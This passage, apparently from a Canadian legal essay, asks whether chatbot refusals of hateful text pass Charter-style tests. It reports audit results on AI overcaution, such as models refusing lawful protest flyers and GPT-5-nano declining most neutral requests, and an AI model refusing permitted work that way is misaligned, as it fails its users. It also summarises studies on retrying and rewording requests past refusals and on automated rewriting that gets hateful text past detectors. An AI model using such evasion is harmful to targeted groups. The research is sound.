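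The formula counts a text that nobody reads the same as one that goes viral. It also treats a replacement as either equivalent or useless, when a clumsier text might do half the harm. And it leaves out people who never ask because they expect a refusal, which makes refusing look less effective than it is. The blocking rate and the substitution rate must also describe the same users, so the first should not come from tests with determined attackers if the second comes from data on bored teenagers.

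### How much the chatbots block

The best available evidence on blocking in Canada's main chatbots is the McGill audit by Steel and colleagues, who tested them in May and June 2026. Two of the audit's ten harmful objectives were to obtain hateful text, one portraying a religious minority as a threat to society and the other dehumanising a racial or ethnic minority.

They pursued each objective three times in English and three times in French on each of seven apps and APIs, in conversations of up to 20 exchanges. The AI judge scored every answer out of five for how convincing it was and for how specific it was, and gave refusals zero. An attempt succeeded only if the answer scored at least four on both. People then reviewed the transcripts and found few errors.

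In a companion memo, Steel and colleagues describe a "fortyfold gap" between products overall. On hatred, the Meta AI app complied with none of 12 attempts, and Claude's app also refused every time. Claude's API complied only once across all six kinds of harm, so it failed at most once on hatred. The audit's written findings give no separate hatred counts for ChatGPT or Gemini. Their overall rates are a poor guide to how they handle hatred because those rates include other harms. ChatGPT's app, for example, helped with intimate deepfakes in all six attempts.

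Twelve attempts is also a very small sample. If each attempt were independent, a product that complied with one attempt in five would still have about a 7% chance of refusing all twelve. For this reason, Steel and colleagues treat their category results as rough indications. Meta AI's filter also often ended conversations at a harmless opening message, so its perfect score on hatred doesn't show that the filter detects hatred.

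Most people who ask for hateful text probably give up sooner than the audit's simulated user, so the chatbots probably block a larger share of ordinary hateful requests than the audit's figures imply. The figures may be more accurate for organised propagandists, whom companies have most reason to worry about.

Its most troubling result for the rational connection argument is how often repeated attempts had different outcomes. In 27% of the 140 combinations of system, language and objective, each tried up to three times, the product complied fully on one attempt and resisted on another. This happened in half of Gemini's combinations and 35% of ChatGPT's, compared with 10% for Meta AI and 5% for Claude's API. Some of the variation came from the simulated user, who wrote new messages each time, but a real user would also vary his wording. For many users of the weaker products, the easiest way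 to get a refused answer is therefore to try the same chatbot again.

A measured blocking rate may also go out of date quickly, so a company that defends its refusals with last year's tests may be relying on results that no longer apply to its product. When Google updated Gemini during the audit, the researchers repeated their API tests and found that the overall success rate had barely changed, from 58% to 62%. But successful attempts to obtain self-harm content had fallen from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while successful attempts to obtain messages bullying a child had risen from 1 of 6 to all 6.

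### Where a refused user can go

A user who is refused can most easily turn to another commercial chatbot. Steel and colleagues argue that competition corrects excessive caution, because a product that refuses too much loses users to one that doesn't. Competition also lets a propagandist leave a strict product for a lenient one, so the effect of one company's refusals depends on its competitors' policies. If every major chatbot but one refuses, those refusals may have little effect on people who know about the exception, and the lenient company could do a lot of good by changing its policy. A common legal minimum, such as the one in Bill C-34, would make this kind of switching harder.

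It would do much less about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters or any record of the conversation. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, tested six of them alongside three models that OpenAI runs on its own computers. They asked each model for text about 34 identity groups, such as religions and ethnic origins, with half the requests seeking negative text and half seeking positive or neutral text. They sent each request both plainly and with added wording meant to overcome refusals, which gave 1,836 answers per model.

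| Model | Open weights | Hateful answers | Declined or gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Yes | 1,253 | 6 |
| Vicuna | Yes | 874 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | Yes | 873 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | Yes | 857 | 8 |
| OPT | Yes | 742 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 455 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | No | 0 | 1,137 |
| GPT-5-nano | No | 0 | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 | 1,520 |

Mistral's model almost never refused. It wrote hateful text in more than half of its answers, so some of that text must have come from requests for neutral or positive text. GPT-OSS, whose weights OpenAI released for download, wrote no hateful text, so an open-weight model can refuse as consistently as a hosted one. But this result covers only the version OpenAI released, and anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to refuse less.

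The totals overstate how often the models write hateful text on request. Across all nine, about 13% of plain requests produced hateful text, compared with 39% of those with the added wording. The labels also came from an AI judge, which agreed with people 88% of the time but was more likely to mislabel harmless text as hateful than the reverse. Most of the open models were small and old, and some wrote nonsense, whereas a propagandist today could choose from much better ones.

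When Becker and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment, GPT-4 wrote no hateful answers, down from 312 in the original study, apparently because the added wording no longer worked on it. The researchers used the same downloaded versions of Vicuna and the other older open models as before, and these wrote somewhat more hateful text than in the original study. Some substitution will remain possible even if every company adopts strict rules, because a company can tighten a model it hosts but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

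A substitute can be available without people using it. Running an open model takes some technical knowledge and a reasonably good computer, and many people who type a hateful request on a phone will give up after a refusal. No study has measured what share of refused users do so, which leaves the second half of the net effect formula a guess. An AI company could partly estimate this share by counting the users in its logs who stop after one refusal, though it would not see whether they moved to a competitor. It could also work with a social media platform to check whether hateful posts became less common after the AI company tightened its rules.

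### How volume changes the argument

Each refusal seems to matter less when one person can produce thousands of hateful texts. Stopping a leaflet in 1970 might have kept a neighbourhood from ever seeing it, but a user whose request is refused today may replace the text within a minute, and there is already more hateful text than anyone could read. If readers' attention is what limits a campaign's reach, a campaign with half as many texts may reach nearly as many people.

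The case for refusing is that producing hateful text in volume is worthwhile only while it is easy. A campaign needs many different texts because identical ones look like the work of one person and are easy for platforms to find and remove. Writing a thousand variations by hand would take weeks. If the main chatbots refuse, the campaigner must spend time on failed attempts, replace blocked accounts, or learn to run a model himself. A small obstacle that would hardly bother someone who wants one post takes up far more time when a campaigner meets it a thousand times.

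This argument is right about accounts and time but weak on money. Steel and colleagues paid about $42 for roughly 26,000 requests to commercial services, including the judges' answers, or about a sixth of a cent each. At this price, a campaigner who failed nine times in ten would still pay less than two cents for each success. The $42 doesn't cover the model that played the user, which the researchers ran for free on a university computer, but a serious campaign could find a computer too.

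The obstacle also does not always recur, because a campaigner who sets up an open model can then produce each text with almost no effort. Refusal may deter an angry amateur or delay a small group, but an organisation with a technician will set up such a model and carry on.

So refusals probably do the most good against casual users and the least against professional campaigns, which can most easily do without the product. This weakens a company's case if it justifies its rule by pointing to industrial-scale propaganda. It should instead point to the many people who would post something hateful if a chatbot wrote it in seconds, but who wouldn't bother to write it themselves or install anything. Each post may have few readers, but there could be a great many posts. The company could also point to products like Grok that publish their own answers, for which users have no equivalent substitute.

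Refusals very likely keep some hateful texts from reaching the public, because many people give up when something is inconvenient. That is enough for a rational connection under the standard in *RJR*, and a court would not require the company to quantify the effect. But this reasoning does not show whether the benefit is large.

### A condemnation that one person sees

In *Keegstra*, Dickson also answered doubts about effectiveness by arguing that a criminal law and its trials publicly condemn hatred even if they don't reduce it. He gave the same answer in *Taylor*, where critics doubted that human rights law reduced hate propaganda. According to the Supreme Court of Canada in *Whatcott*, he replied that hearing a complaint and ordering the speaker to stop "reminds Canadians of our fundamental commitment to equality of opportunity". A chatbot company might hope to use this argument by treating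 every refusal as a small condemnation of hatred.

The argument applies poorly to chatbot refusals, because Dickson's examples were public. When a chatbot refuses to write an antisemitic poem, only the person who asked for it finds out, so the refusal gives Jewish readers no reassurance. It may remind a thoughtless user that he has asked for something ugly, which has a little value, but a committed antisemite is more likely to see it as proof that someone is hiding the truth. A company also does not speak for society as Parliament does, especially if people suspect it is protecting its brand.

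A company can publicly condemn hateful content by publishing its rule against writing it, with reasons, and reporting how it applies the rule. Targeted groups could then know that a widely used product will not write propaganda against them. The reaction to Grok's posts suggests that people do draw conclusions about a company from what its chatbot writes. But most of this effect would come from the published rule. One more private refusal would add almost nothing, although the company has to refuse often enough for people to believe the rule.

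Refusals that prevent nothing are also hard to justify as condemnation. If the company made condemning hatred a second objective, every refusal would automatically achieve it, even a mistaken one. Parliament could rely on condemnation because a court had to find, in public and beyond a reasonable doubt, that the accused had wilfully promoted hatred, but a chatbot makes no such finding about the user it refuses.

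## Rational connection when hateful text is reworded to pass the filter

Instead of switching to another product, a refused user can reword his request until the chatbot accepts it, or alter a hateful text he already has until it passes a social media platform's filter. This is *adaptation*, which means changing a request or text so that its hateful meaning gets past a filter. It weakens the case for refusing, because the people who take the most trouble to adapt may be the ones the company most wants to stop. Courts have dealt with indirectly worded hatred for much longer than filters have, and have an advantage that filters can't easily copy.

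### Judges and filters

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Krymowski* (2005) arose from a demonstration in August 1997, when about 25 people protested outside a motel in Scarborough, Ontario, where Roma refugee claimants were staying. Their placards included "Honk if you hate Gypsies" and "Canada is not a Trash Can". Some demonstrators gave Nazi salutes, and witnesses heard chants of "White power". The Crown charged six people with wilfully promoting hatred against Roma.

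Defence lawyers argued that the Crown had proved hostility only towards "gypsies" and had no evidence that gypsies were Roma. The Crown offered the trial judge five dictionaries, but he found their definitions too inconsistent to rely on and acquitted all the accused. Two appeal courts upheld the acquittals.

The Supreme Court unanimously ordered new trials. Justice Charron held that the Crown did not have to prove that "Roma" and "gypsies" were interchangeable. The trial judge should have considered all the evidence of whom the demonstrators targeted, including the choice of motel, the Nazi symbols and the Nazis' persecution of the Roma. She suggested asking whether the Crown could have proved the offence even if nobody had used the word "gypsies".

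Charron's reasoning also covers people who use a code, although the demonstrators did not. If propagandists start calling a group by the name of a fruit, Parliament does not have to add that word to the Criminal Code. A judge can work out from the circumstances whom they mean, and might treat the disguise as evidence that they knew what they were doing. The test in *Whatcott* is equally flexible, because its reasonable person is "aware of the context and circumstances".

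The trial judge in *Krymowski* made the same mistake as a crude filter by looking for a particular word. Most current filters instead score a whole text, and a chatbot can take account of an entire conversation. The gap between judges and machines in understanding meaning may therefore keep shrinking.

A more lasting difference is the consequence of a failed attempt. Someone who wants to find out whether a disguised slogan is criminal has to publish it and risk prosecution. A chatbot or filter responds within seconds, in private and usually without a penalty, so the user can learn a little more about where the boundary is from each response and try again. Even a filter that interprets meaning fairly well could fail against someone who can test it hundreds of times.

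However, a company that discovers a new way of disguising hateful text can change its filter much faster than a court can rule. The ruling in *Krymowski* came seven and a half years after the protest and only ordered new trials.

### Rewording the request and altering the text

A user can reword a request to get past a chatbot's refusal, which defeats the AI company's rule directly. A user can also alter a finished text to get past the detector that a platform uses to screen posts. The AI company has no control over such alterations, and the text may not have come from its product.

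Evidence about platform filters does not necessarily apply to chatbot refusals, or the reverse. The two overlap somewhat because AI developers use the same kind of detector to clean training data, test models and screen conversations. But a chatbot can refuse before it generates any hateful text, whereas a platform has to judge whatever someone posts.

The replication study by Becker and colleagues gives AI companies some encouragement about reworded requests. It retested two additions to the wording that had overcome refusals in the original study. Neither still worked on GPT-4, and only one worked on GPT-3.5, whose hateful answers fell from 1,079 to 455.

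These results show that a company can block a known trick. The researchers used fixed wording and never changed it after a refusal, so the results don't show whether a determined user would fail. The McGill audit, whose simulated user kept trying, is better evidence on this question, and it found large differences between products.

### How well detectors work on unaltered text

The most detailed evidence about finished texts comes from the original study, *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It asked six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open models Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT) for text about 34 identity groups. Two researchers labelled each of the 11,016 answers by hand, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Removing the refusals left 7,838 texts, of which 3,641 were hateful.

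They then ran eight detectors on these texts, including Google's Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation and TweetHate, an open-source detector trained on tweets. They scored each detector with a measure called F1, which is high only if the detector catches most hateful texts and raises few false alarms. TweetHate did best with 0.864 out of a perfect 1, followed by Moderation with 0.852, and the weakest detector scored 0.730.

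Moderation did fairly well but made many errors. It caught about 90% of the hateful texts, and about 19% of the texts it flagged were not hateful. The detectors generally did worse on posts written by people, which matters for a platform where people still write most posts.

The detectors also did worse on GPT-4's writing than on GPT-3.5's, largely because 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective passed 82% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46% of GPT-4's. So a change in how a model writes can greatly increase a detector's false alarms even when nobody is trying to evade detection.

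### How far the results fell under simulated campaigns

Shen and colleagues next simulated a campaign against Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate. They chose 120 hateful texts that all three detectors had caught and altered them with five automated techniques. Every technique got at least 73% of the texts past each detector, and the most successful got about 97% past each.

An altered text may pass because it is no longer hateful, in which case the detector is right. The researchers checked samples by hand. For four of the five techniques, between 71% and 100% of the altered texts were as hateful as before and had the same target, but for the fifth, fewer than 45% were. They also ran a stricter version of the best technique, designed to keep the target clear. Fewer texts got through, but at least 95% of those checked were still as hateful as the originals.

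The attack was much less successful when the attacker had almost no contact with the real detector while preparing the texts, which gave the platform little chance to notice.

| Detector | F1 on unaltered text | Texts evading it, best technique | Texts evading it, stricter version | Texts evading it, stealthier scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.821 | 96.6% | 85.2% | 38–49% |
| Moderation | 0.852 | 97.4% | 95.5% | 25–37% |
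| TweetHate | 0.864 | 97.5% | 95.2% | 21–51% |

The detector that did best on unaltered text was no safer than the others against the most effective evasion technique. A company therefore can't use a good score on ordinary text as evidence that its filter will withstand a campaign to evade it.

The detectors may have been easier to evade in the simulation than they would be in practice. The attacker could see each detector's numerical score, whereas someone posting on a platform may learn only whether the post stayed up. The simulation also tested the detectors without the moderators, user reports and account bans that a platform can add. Because no propagandists took part, it shows only what an attacker could do.

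### What the replication confirmed

Becker and colleagues repeated the campaigns in 2026. On the same 120 texts, most success rates against Perspective and TweetHate were within one percentage point of the originals. But they found that the sample had been slightly too easy. At the threshold used to score the campaign, six of the 120 texts passed the Moderation detector before anyone altered them. On a new random sample, success rates were about six points lower on average.

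The main result held after this correction and on a new set of texts that included Mistral's, where the best technique still succeeded more than 91% of the time. The stealthier scenario also worked, although its success rate varied widely with the detector and the texts.

By then, OpenAI had replaced its detector with a version that was about five points more robust on average, and 13 points more robust against the stricter version of the best technique. Even so, the least effective technique got 71% of the original texts and 67% of the new sample past it. The researchers judged about 80% of the texts that got through to be as hateful as before, though they hand-checked only small samples. OpenAI had received the original findings before publication, so this modest gain suggests that detectors are harder to repair than a chatbot's response to two known phrases.

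Unlike in the original study, most of the detectors wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about them and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one whose author was glad to be gay. The researchers traced the problem to the thresholds they had chosen, because it disappeared when they reran the test on the original results. Someone writing proudly about being gay has no reason to expect the text to be blocked, and so no reason to disguise it.

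### The selection argument

According to the *selection argument*, adaptation gradually changes whom a filter stops. Determined users learn to get through, while casual users and people with legitimate purposes don't, so refusals fall increasingly on people the rule was not meant to stop.

Suppose a chatbot refuses 100 requests a day. Sixty come from casual users who want something hateful, 20 from determined propagandists, and 20 from people such as historians and moderators whom the company never meant to stop. One refusal in five is a mistake. If all the propagandists learn to get through and nobody else does, 80 refusals remain and one in four is a mistake. In general:

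**mistaken share = L ÷ (L + C + D × (1 − a))**

Here L, C and D are the numbers of refused requests from legitimate, casual and determined users before anyone adapts, and *a* is the share of determined users' requests that get through after they adapt.

In this example the filter still wrongly refuses 20 people a day. Now that the propagandists have adapted, it does less good but the same amount of harm. That loss does not make the filter harsher, but it would become harsher if the company responded by blocking more kinds of request.

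The share of refusals that are mistakes can also rise because the filter is working. Suppose 50 of the 60 casual users stop asking because they know the chatbot will refuse. Only 30 refusals a day remain, and two-thirds of them are mistakes, but the filter still keeps those 50 people from getting hateful text. A company can't tell from its record of refusals whether users gave up or got past the filter, so it would need to estimate how many hateful requests now succeed.

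Justice McLachlin similarly worried in her *Keegstra* dissent that the hate-promotion offence would silence cautious people and barely affect committed hate-mongers. She was concerned about people keeping quiet for fear of prosecution, whereas a historian using a chatbot has little to fear from asking but doesn't get an answer.

### What the argument depends on

The selection argument works only if several things are true:

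- Determined users get through by rewording more often than other people do.
- People with legitimate purposes usually can't get through, or give up before they do.
- Users find new wordings faster than the company can block them.
- Adapting costs a determined user less than the text is worth to him.

The claim about legitimate users is the least certain. If a chatbot refuses a historian's request, she can explain that she is a historian, and a good chatbot may then help. If this usually works, the argument is much weaker. But a propagandist can give the same explanation, and the chatbot has no easy way to check it. A company that accepts such explanations will wrongly refuse fewer people, but it will also make its filter easier to get around.

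Casual users may not need to work around refusals themselves if someone else has already done it. Shen and colleagues found a custom version of ChatGPT in OpenAI's own store with the name "Hate" and the description "A bot that hates everything". It suggested the request "make a Facebook post" and wrote a hateful post when asked. If such shortcuts are common, refusals stop even fewer of the people they are meant to stop. However, if casual users can easily find a shortcut, the company can also easily find and remove it.

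Quick repairs would be good evidence against the argument. OpenAI's models stopped responding to most of the old wordings, which weakens the argument for requests, but the company's detector improved by only five points, which supports the argument for finished texts. Neither result shows how long a newly discovered wording keeps working, which a company would most need to publish.

The argument would also fail if rewording took enough time and effort to deter most determined users. Most of the techniques in HateBench needed more than 100 attempts per text, and the best one needed 329 on average against Perspective. Becker and colleagues could send Perspective only one request per second on its free tier, and at that rate 329 attempts would take more than five minutes. That would deter someone with a passing grudge, but a campaigner can leave a computer running. Shen and colleagues suggest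 that companies watch for bursts of very similar queries, which would make the attempts slower and riskier.

Neither study observed real users, so the selection argument is still a plausible prediction. A company could test it by having reviewers judge what each person in a sample of refused users was trying to do, and recording who reworded the request and who eventually succeeded. The argument would be wrong if historians got through as often as propagandists. If propagandists got through far more often, the company would have to explain what its refusals still achieved.

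### When an imperfect filter is still rational

Chief Justice Dickson wrote in *Keegstra* that a law can be rational without being fully effective, and the same reasoning applies to filters. A filter that some people evade by rewording hateful text still stops people who don't reword it.

McLachlin wanted more proof, but according to the Supreme Court of Canada, she still thought judges should defer to Parliament when it is doubtful whether a law will achieve its ends. She found no rational connection when a law seemed likely to work against its own objective. Rewording usually makes a filter less useful but not counterproductive, so the filter would not fail her test for that reason alone. But she was describing deference to elected legislators, and a company that judges its own filter can't claim the same benefit of the doubt, especially when it could check its logs.

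A filter could backfire by teaching propagandists to write more subtly. Becker and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, SoftHateBench, on which many systems that detect explicit hatred missed hostile arguments that complied with the platforms' rules. A politely worded argument that a minority is dangerous may persuade people whom slurs would repel. But heavily coded hatred reaches fewer people, because many readers won't understand it. Rewording could therefore increase or reduce the overall harm, and a company should not assume that making a text polite makes it harmless.

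Dickson's reply succeeds most clearly if the objective is to reduce casual use, because a workaround makes little difference to someone who never looks for one.

The reply also succeeds if the company aims only to avoid writing hateful text itself, because changes people make to the text elsewhere then don't matter. But that aim makes the Oakes test too easy to pass, and users can defeat even that aim by rewording a request so that the model writes the text.

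The reply is much weaker for organised campaigns. A campaign has a reason to make hundreds of attempts, its members can share what they learn, and it can spread the effort over many posts. It may not need a commercial chatbot. Shen and colleagues describe bots that used GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously racist message board, to publish 15,000 posts there in one day, about 10% of the day's total. Refusals by the main chatbots would not have affected those posts.

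A company that claims its refusals do more than delay campaigns needs evidence from actual campaigns. Preventing a text from being written is more valuable because platforms' detectors are weak, but the people best able to evade a detector are probably also best able to get the text despite a refusal.

When people reword hateful text to pass a filter, one part of the filter can become irrational even if the filter as a whole is useful. Suppose a company blocks a coded term for Jews, and antisemites switch to a new one. After a few years, the only people still typing the old term may be historians, moderators and Jewish users asking what it meant. Blocking it would then have "no impact" on hatred, which Dickson accepted would make a measure irrational. A company that blocks particular words therefore has to keep checking who still uses them. The hate-promotion offence doesn't go out of date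 in this way, because a judge asks what the speaker meant.

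## Minimal impairment and the lawful requests a refusal catches

At the minimal impairment step, a company must show that its refusals restrict users no more than is reasonably necessary to reduce hateful text. The hate-promotion offence passed this step in *Keegstra* largely because it was narrow. It applies only to people who wilfully promote hatred outside private conversation, it allows defences, and no prosecution can begin without the Attorney General's consent. A refusal has no full equivalent of any of these safeguards, so it will also stop people the offence does not cover.

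### What a chatbot can't see

A court decides what a speaker intended after the event, with witnesses and cross-examination. In *Buzzanga*, two men could therefore argue that their hateful-looking leaflet was satire. A chatbot asked to write the leaflet would have had only their request and whatever explanation they gave. A user's wording sometimes reveals his purpose, as when he asks for a note to frighten the Somali family next door, but usually a novelist and a propagandist could type the same request.

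The company also can't tell what the user will do with the text. The offence doesn't cover hatred expressed privately to a friend, and someone who types the same words to a chatbot has not yet communicated them to anyone else. A company that refuses is therefore acting on a prediction that the user will publish the text. This is partly excusable, because the company can't take the text back once the user has it, whereas the state can wait and prosecute whoever publishes it.

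An accused person can call evidence to support a defence, but a user can only explain himself in the conversation. Nobody can check his explanation there, and a filter that scores his latest message may not factor it in. One defence to the offence protects people who point out hateful material in good faith to get it removed. This is a content moderator's job, but if the filter blocks a moderator's request, he has no hearing at which to raise the defence.

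The Attorney General must consent to each prosecution, so a senior official reviews the case before anyone is prosecuted, whereas a filter acts on every request and leaves any human review until later. Consent is still a weaker safeguard than the others because it depends on an official's discretion. Justice McLachlin objected to a similar safeguard in her dissent in *Canada (Human Rights Commission) v. Taylor* (1990), which the Supreme Court of Canada decided on the same day as *Keegstra*. She wrote that Charter rights "cannot be left to the administrative discretion" of people who work for the state. By the same reasoning, a company can't defend a broad rule by promising that its reviewers will apply it sensibly.

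### Recorded messages, flyers and private writing

The telephone service in *Taylor* was quite like a chatbot. In the late 1970s, John Ross Taylor and his far-right Western Guard Party handed out cards inviting people to phone a Toronto number, where callers heard recorded claims of a Jewish conspiracy to destroy Canadian society. The Canadian Human Rights Act then prohibited repeatedly communicating by telephone anything likely to expose people to hatred or contempt because of race, religion or certain other characteristics. A tribunal ordered Taylor and the party to stop, but they carried on, and Taylor went to prison for disobeying the order.

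The law required no proof of intent and allowed no defences, even for true statements. The Court upheld it four to three. Chief Justice Dickson reasoned that much discrimination is unintentional, so a law meant to prevent it has to focus on effects. He admitted that people will censor themselves if they can be condemned for effects they didn't intend. But he thought this acceptable because officials try to settle complaints first, and people can be imprisoned only if they deliberately repeat messages that a tribunal has told them are harmful.

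The Canadian Civil Liberties Association gave a good example of what such a law might catch. To expose discrimination, it had telephoned employment agencies while posing as an employer who wanted only white workers. Dickson agreed that this argument needed a response, but he gave only his general point about intention and did not say whether the calls were lawful. McLachlin thought the law might well prohibit them. A chatbot could similarly refuse someone who asks for a "whites only" job advertisement to test whether a jobs website will reject it.

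Taylor's side also argued that telephone calls are private, that most callers probably agreed with the message, and that anyone who didn't could hang up. Dickson acknowledged upholding the offence in *Keegstra* partly because it spared private communications. But he held that the overall effect of a telephone campaign is "undeniably public", even if each call reaches one person. He agreed with an earlier tribunal that the telephone suits propagandists because it gives listeners "the impression of direct, personal, almost private, contact" and nobody is there to argue back. The word "repeatedly" limited the law to a series of messages, and Dickson suggested that even a series of hateful calls to friends might fall outside it.

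In *Whatcott*, the Supreme Court of Canada again accepted a civil law that applied regardless of the speaker's intention. But the Saskatchewan Code covered only published or displayed material, and both cases involved some kind of public communication.

In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada reviewed the ban on possessing child pornography, which covered even private material. The harm to children is far more direct than the harm in hate propaganda cases, so the case is a useful comparison only for what the Court said about privacy. The majority upheld the ban but exempted, among other things, writings and drawings that a person creates alone and keeps exclusively for personal use, such as a diary. Chief Justice McLachlin wrote that in these cases the law restricted expression "where it borders on thought". If even that law had to exempt private writing, a rule against hateful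 text should too.

However, the exemption does not quite fit a chatbot's text. The Criminal Law Notebook, an online reference work, quotes the Saskatchewan Court of Appeal as saying in *R. v. Fisher* (2022) that self-creation and complete privacy "weighed heavily" in *Sharpe*. A user does not create a chatbot's text alone, and the company may keep a copy. McLachlin also thought private writing was unlikely to change its author's attitudes much because the ideas were already his, but a chatbot can give a user hateful arguments he had never thought of.

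| Rule | Intention | Public communication | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-promotion offence | Must promote hatred wilfully | Required, since private conversation is exempt | Four in *Keegstra*, including truth (three since Bill C-9) |
| Telephone law in *Taylor* | Irrelevant until someone disobeys an order | A series of telephone messages | None |
| Saskatchewan Code in *Whatcott* | Irrelevant | Published or displayed material | No defence of truth |
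| Possession offence in *Sharpe* | The Crown must prove a guilty mind | Not required, but some private material is exempt | Artistic merit, education, science, medicine and the public good |
| Typical chatbot refusal | Usually unknown | Not required | Whatever the user can explain in the conversation |

*Taylor* fits a chatbot best, because each caller was alone with a machine that was also answering many other people. It strongly supports a company that stops its chatbot from volunteering a conspiracy theory to people who ask about the news. It gives much less support for refusing one user who asks for specific content and may show it to nobody, which is closer to the calls to friends that Dickson thought might be lawful. A company can therefore refuse without proof of intention when it sees signs of repetition or publication, such as a request for fifty posts, but it needs a better reason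 when it sees neither.

The company might reply that a user can publish any text the AI writes. The government made a similar argument in *Sharpe*, where McLachlin accepted that private material might fall into the wrong hands. But she thought prohibiting a large amount of harmless material to guard against a small risk suggested that the law was too broad. The reply is strong when a user requests a leaflet, which has little use except distribution, but weak when a user asks why an old leaflet persuaded people.

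### Four people a filter may stop

Suppose a novelist is writing about a radio preacher in the 1930s and asks an AI to write his sermon against the Jews. The sermon has to be persuasive, or readers won't understand why the town followed him. But a persuasive sermon would also work as propaganda if someone cut it out of the novel. If she has spent an hour discussing the plot, her purpose is fairly clear from the conversation, but a filter that reads only her last message will miss it.

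A chatbot can summarize a Nazi pamphlet for a historian by reporting what it claimed, explaining what was false and quoting very little. A propagandist would have almost no use for that summary, so refusing to write it would hinder the historian's work while preventing almost no harm.

A content moderator is the hardest to distinguish from a campaigner. To train a classifier, a moderator may need three hundred hateful comments in different styles, some in coded language, and a campaigner wants the same thing. Researchers also need hateful text. Shen and colleagues could not have tested detectors on AI-written hatred in HateBench if every model had refused to write any. If the moderator is anonymous, a company has better reason to refuse her than to refuse any of the other three people.

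A Muslim comedian might ask for a speech by a ridiculous politician who blames Muslims for the weather. The joke depends on exaggeration and on who is telling it, but a filter may detect only hostile statements about Muslims. Such mistakes may harm minority writers more than most because they write about their own groups so often. Becker and colleagues' tests illustrate the risk. Some detectors wrongly flagged harmless texts about gay people, although the problem depended on the thresholds.

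The law in *Sharpe* suggests how a chatbot could accommodate these users without knowing their intent. The law then had defences for artistic merit and for educational, scientific or medical purposes. According to the Supreme Court of Canada, the second defence depended on the purpose the material could objectively serve, whatever the accused's reason for having it. The Court also interpreted art generously enough to include works of dubious quality. A chatbot can apply this kind of test because the test concerns the text. It can recognise a sermon as fiction when the text includes a congregation and a doubting listener, or a summary as history when it attributes every claim to the pamphlet.

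A propagandist could exploit an exception for fiction by asking for the sermon as part of a story and then deleting the story. Nobody knows how often this would happen, but the burden of proof is on the company, so it would need evidence that this abuse was common enough to justify refusing novelists. In *Sharpe*, the judges wrote exceptions into an offence that was sound in most of its applications instead of striking it down. A company whose filter mostly works can likewise keep the filter and add exceptions.

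### How often chatbots refuse too much

The preacher's sermon contains hateful text that has a lawful use, whereas an essay in favour of cutting immigration may be controversial without containing any hatred. Refusing to write the essay is harder to defend because none of the Canadian definitions of hatred covers it. Most research on over-refusal concerns requests like the essay, so it provides little evidence of how chatbots treat the novelist.

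The think tank The Future of Free Speech reviewed six AI systems in February 2024 and found that broad, vague rules often led to undue restrictions on speech. Its 2025 study of eight models, by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, found that outright refusals had become rare, even on subjects such as elections, human rights and misinformation. Only Alibaba's Qwen systematically refused. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which the think tank had also assessed in 2024, engaged with a wider range of views than before.

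They also found modest evidence of "soft moderation", in which a model answers but argues against what the user asked for. A count of refusals leaves out these answers, even though the novelist could not use a sermon in which her preacher keeps apologising for his opinions.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found more refusals on a narrower subject. In March 2026, its researchers sent ten models from six companies seven kinds of request about political leaders and institutions. The requests covered five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 responses. They used APIs with the cloud providers' extra filters turned off, so the results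 describe the models themselves better than they describe any consumer app.

| Request | Refused, places that permit criticism | Refused, places that punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Argument for violence, or satire depicting or endorsing it | 94% | 92% |

Only the flyers and poems are clear examples of over-refusal. The researchers sent their requests from Australia, where people may lawfully criticise the Chinese government. A chatbot that won't give its own opinion barely restricts users, who can still express theirs. A company may have good reasons not to write in favour of violence, although the high refusal rate suggests that satirists who write about violence will also have trouble getting help.

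The Board could not tell whether the difference between 14% and 34% came from deliberate choices or from patterns in the training data. The law alone cannot explain it, because Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protection of speech. The Board also counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal, so its figures cannot be compared directly with counts of outright refusals. The study does show that models can refuse the same kind of lawful request much more often for some targets than for others. A company should check whether its hate speech rule has a similar bias, for example by comparing requests for criticism of different religions.

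Users also couldn't predict whether a model would accept a request. Asked five times for a protest flyer against each leader, one model wrote three against Japan's prime minister, four against Chile's president and five against Donald Trump. Some models cited a policy against criticising any world leader and then criticised Trump or King Charles. Repeated attempts to obtain harmful content had similarly inconsistent results in the McGill audit. A company can't easily claim to have chosen the narrowest workable rule if its model accepts a request on one attempt and refuses it on the next. The inconsistency does make each refusal less of an obstacle for a lawful user who thinks to try again.

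Neither of these studies tested hateful content, but Becker and colleagues' 2026 replication of HateBench provides an indirect measure. It sent each model 1,836 requests, only half of them for negative text about a group. GPT-5-nano declined or gave no usable answer to 1,521. At most 918 of those were for negative text, so at least 603 of the other 918 requests, or about two-thirds, also got no usable answer. By the same calculation, GPT-4 failed to answer at least 219 of these 918, or about 24%.

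Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5-nano wrote hateful text in this test, but GPT-4 left 384 fewer requests unanswered. On these requests, GPT-5-nano's extra caution prevented no additional hateful text. Minimal impairment calls for this kind of comparison, but the result is not conclusive, because other requests might have led GPT-4 to write hateful text, and some unusable answers may have been badly written rather than refusals. Many requests also included wording meant to overcome refusals, and a model may reasonably decline something that looks like a trick, so ordinary users probably face fewer refusals.

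A more direct test would use pairs of requests containing the same slurs and stereotypes, one for a novel or a history lesson and the other for a hateful leaflet. A company could publish the refusal rate for each kind of request. If the rates were nearly equal, the model would be refusing because of the words, regardless of their purpose.

### Whether a mild restriction has to be narrow

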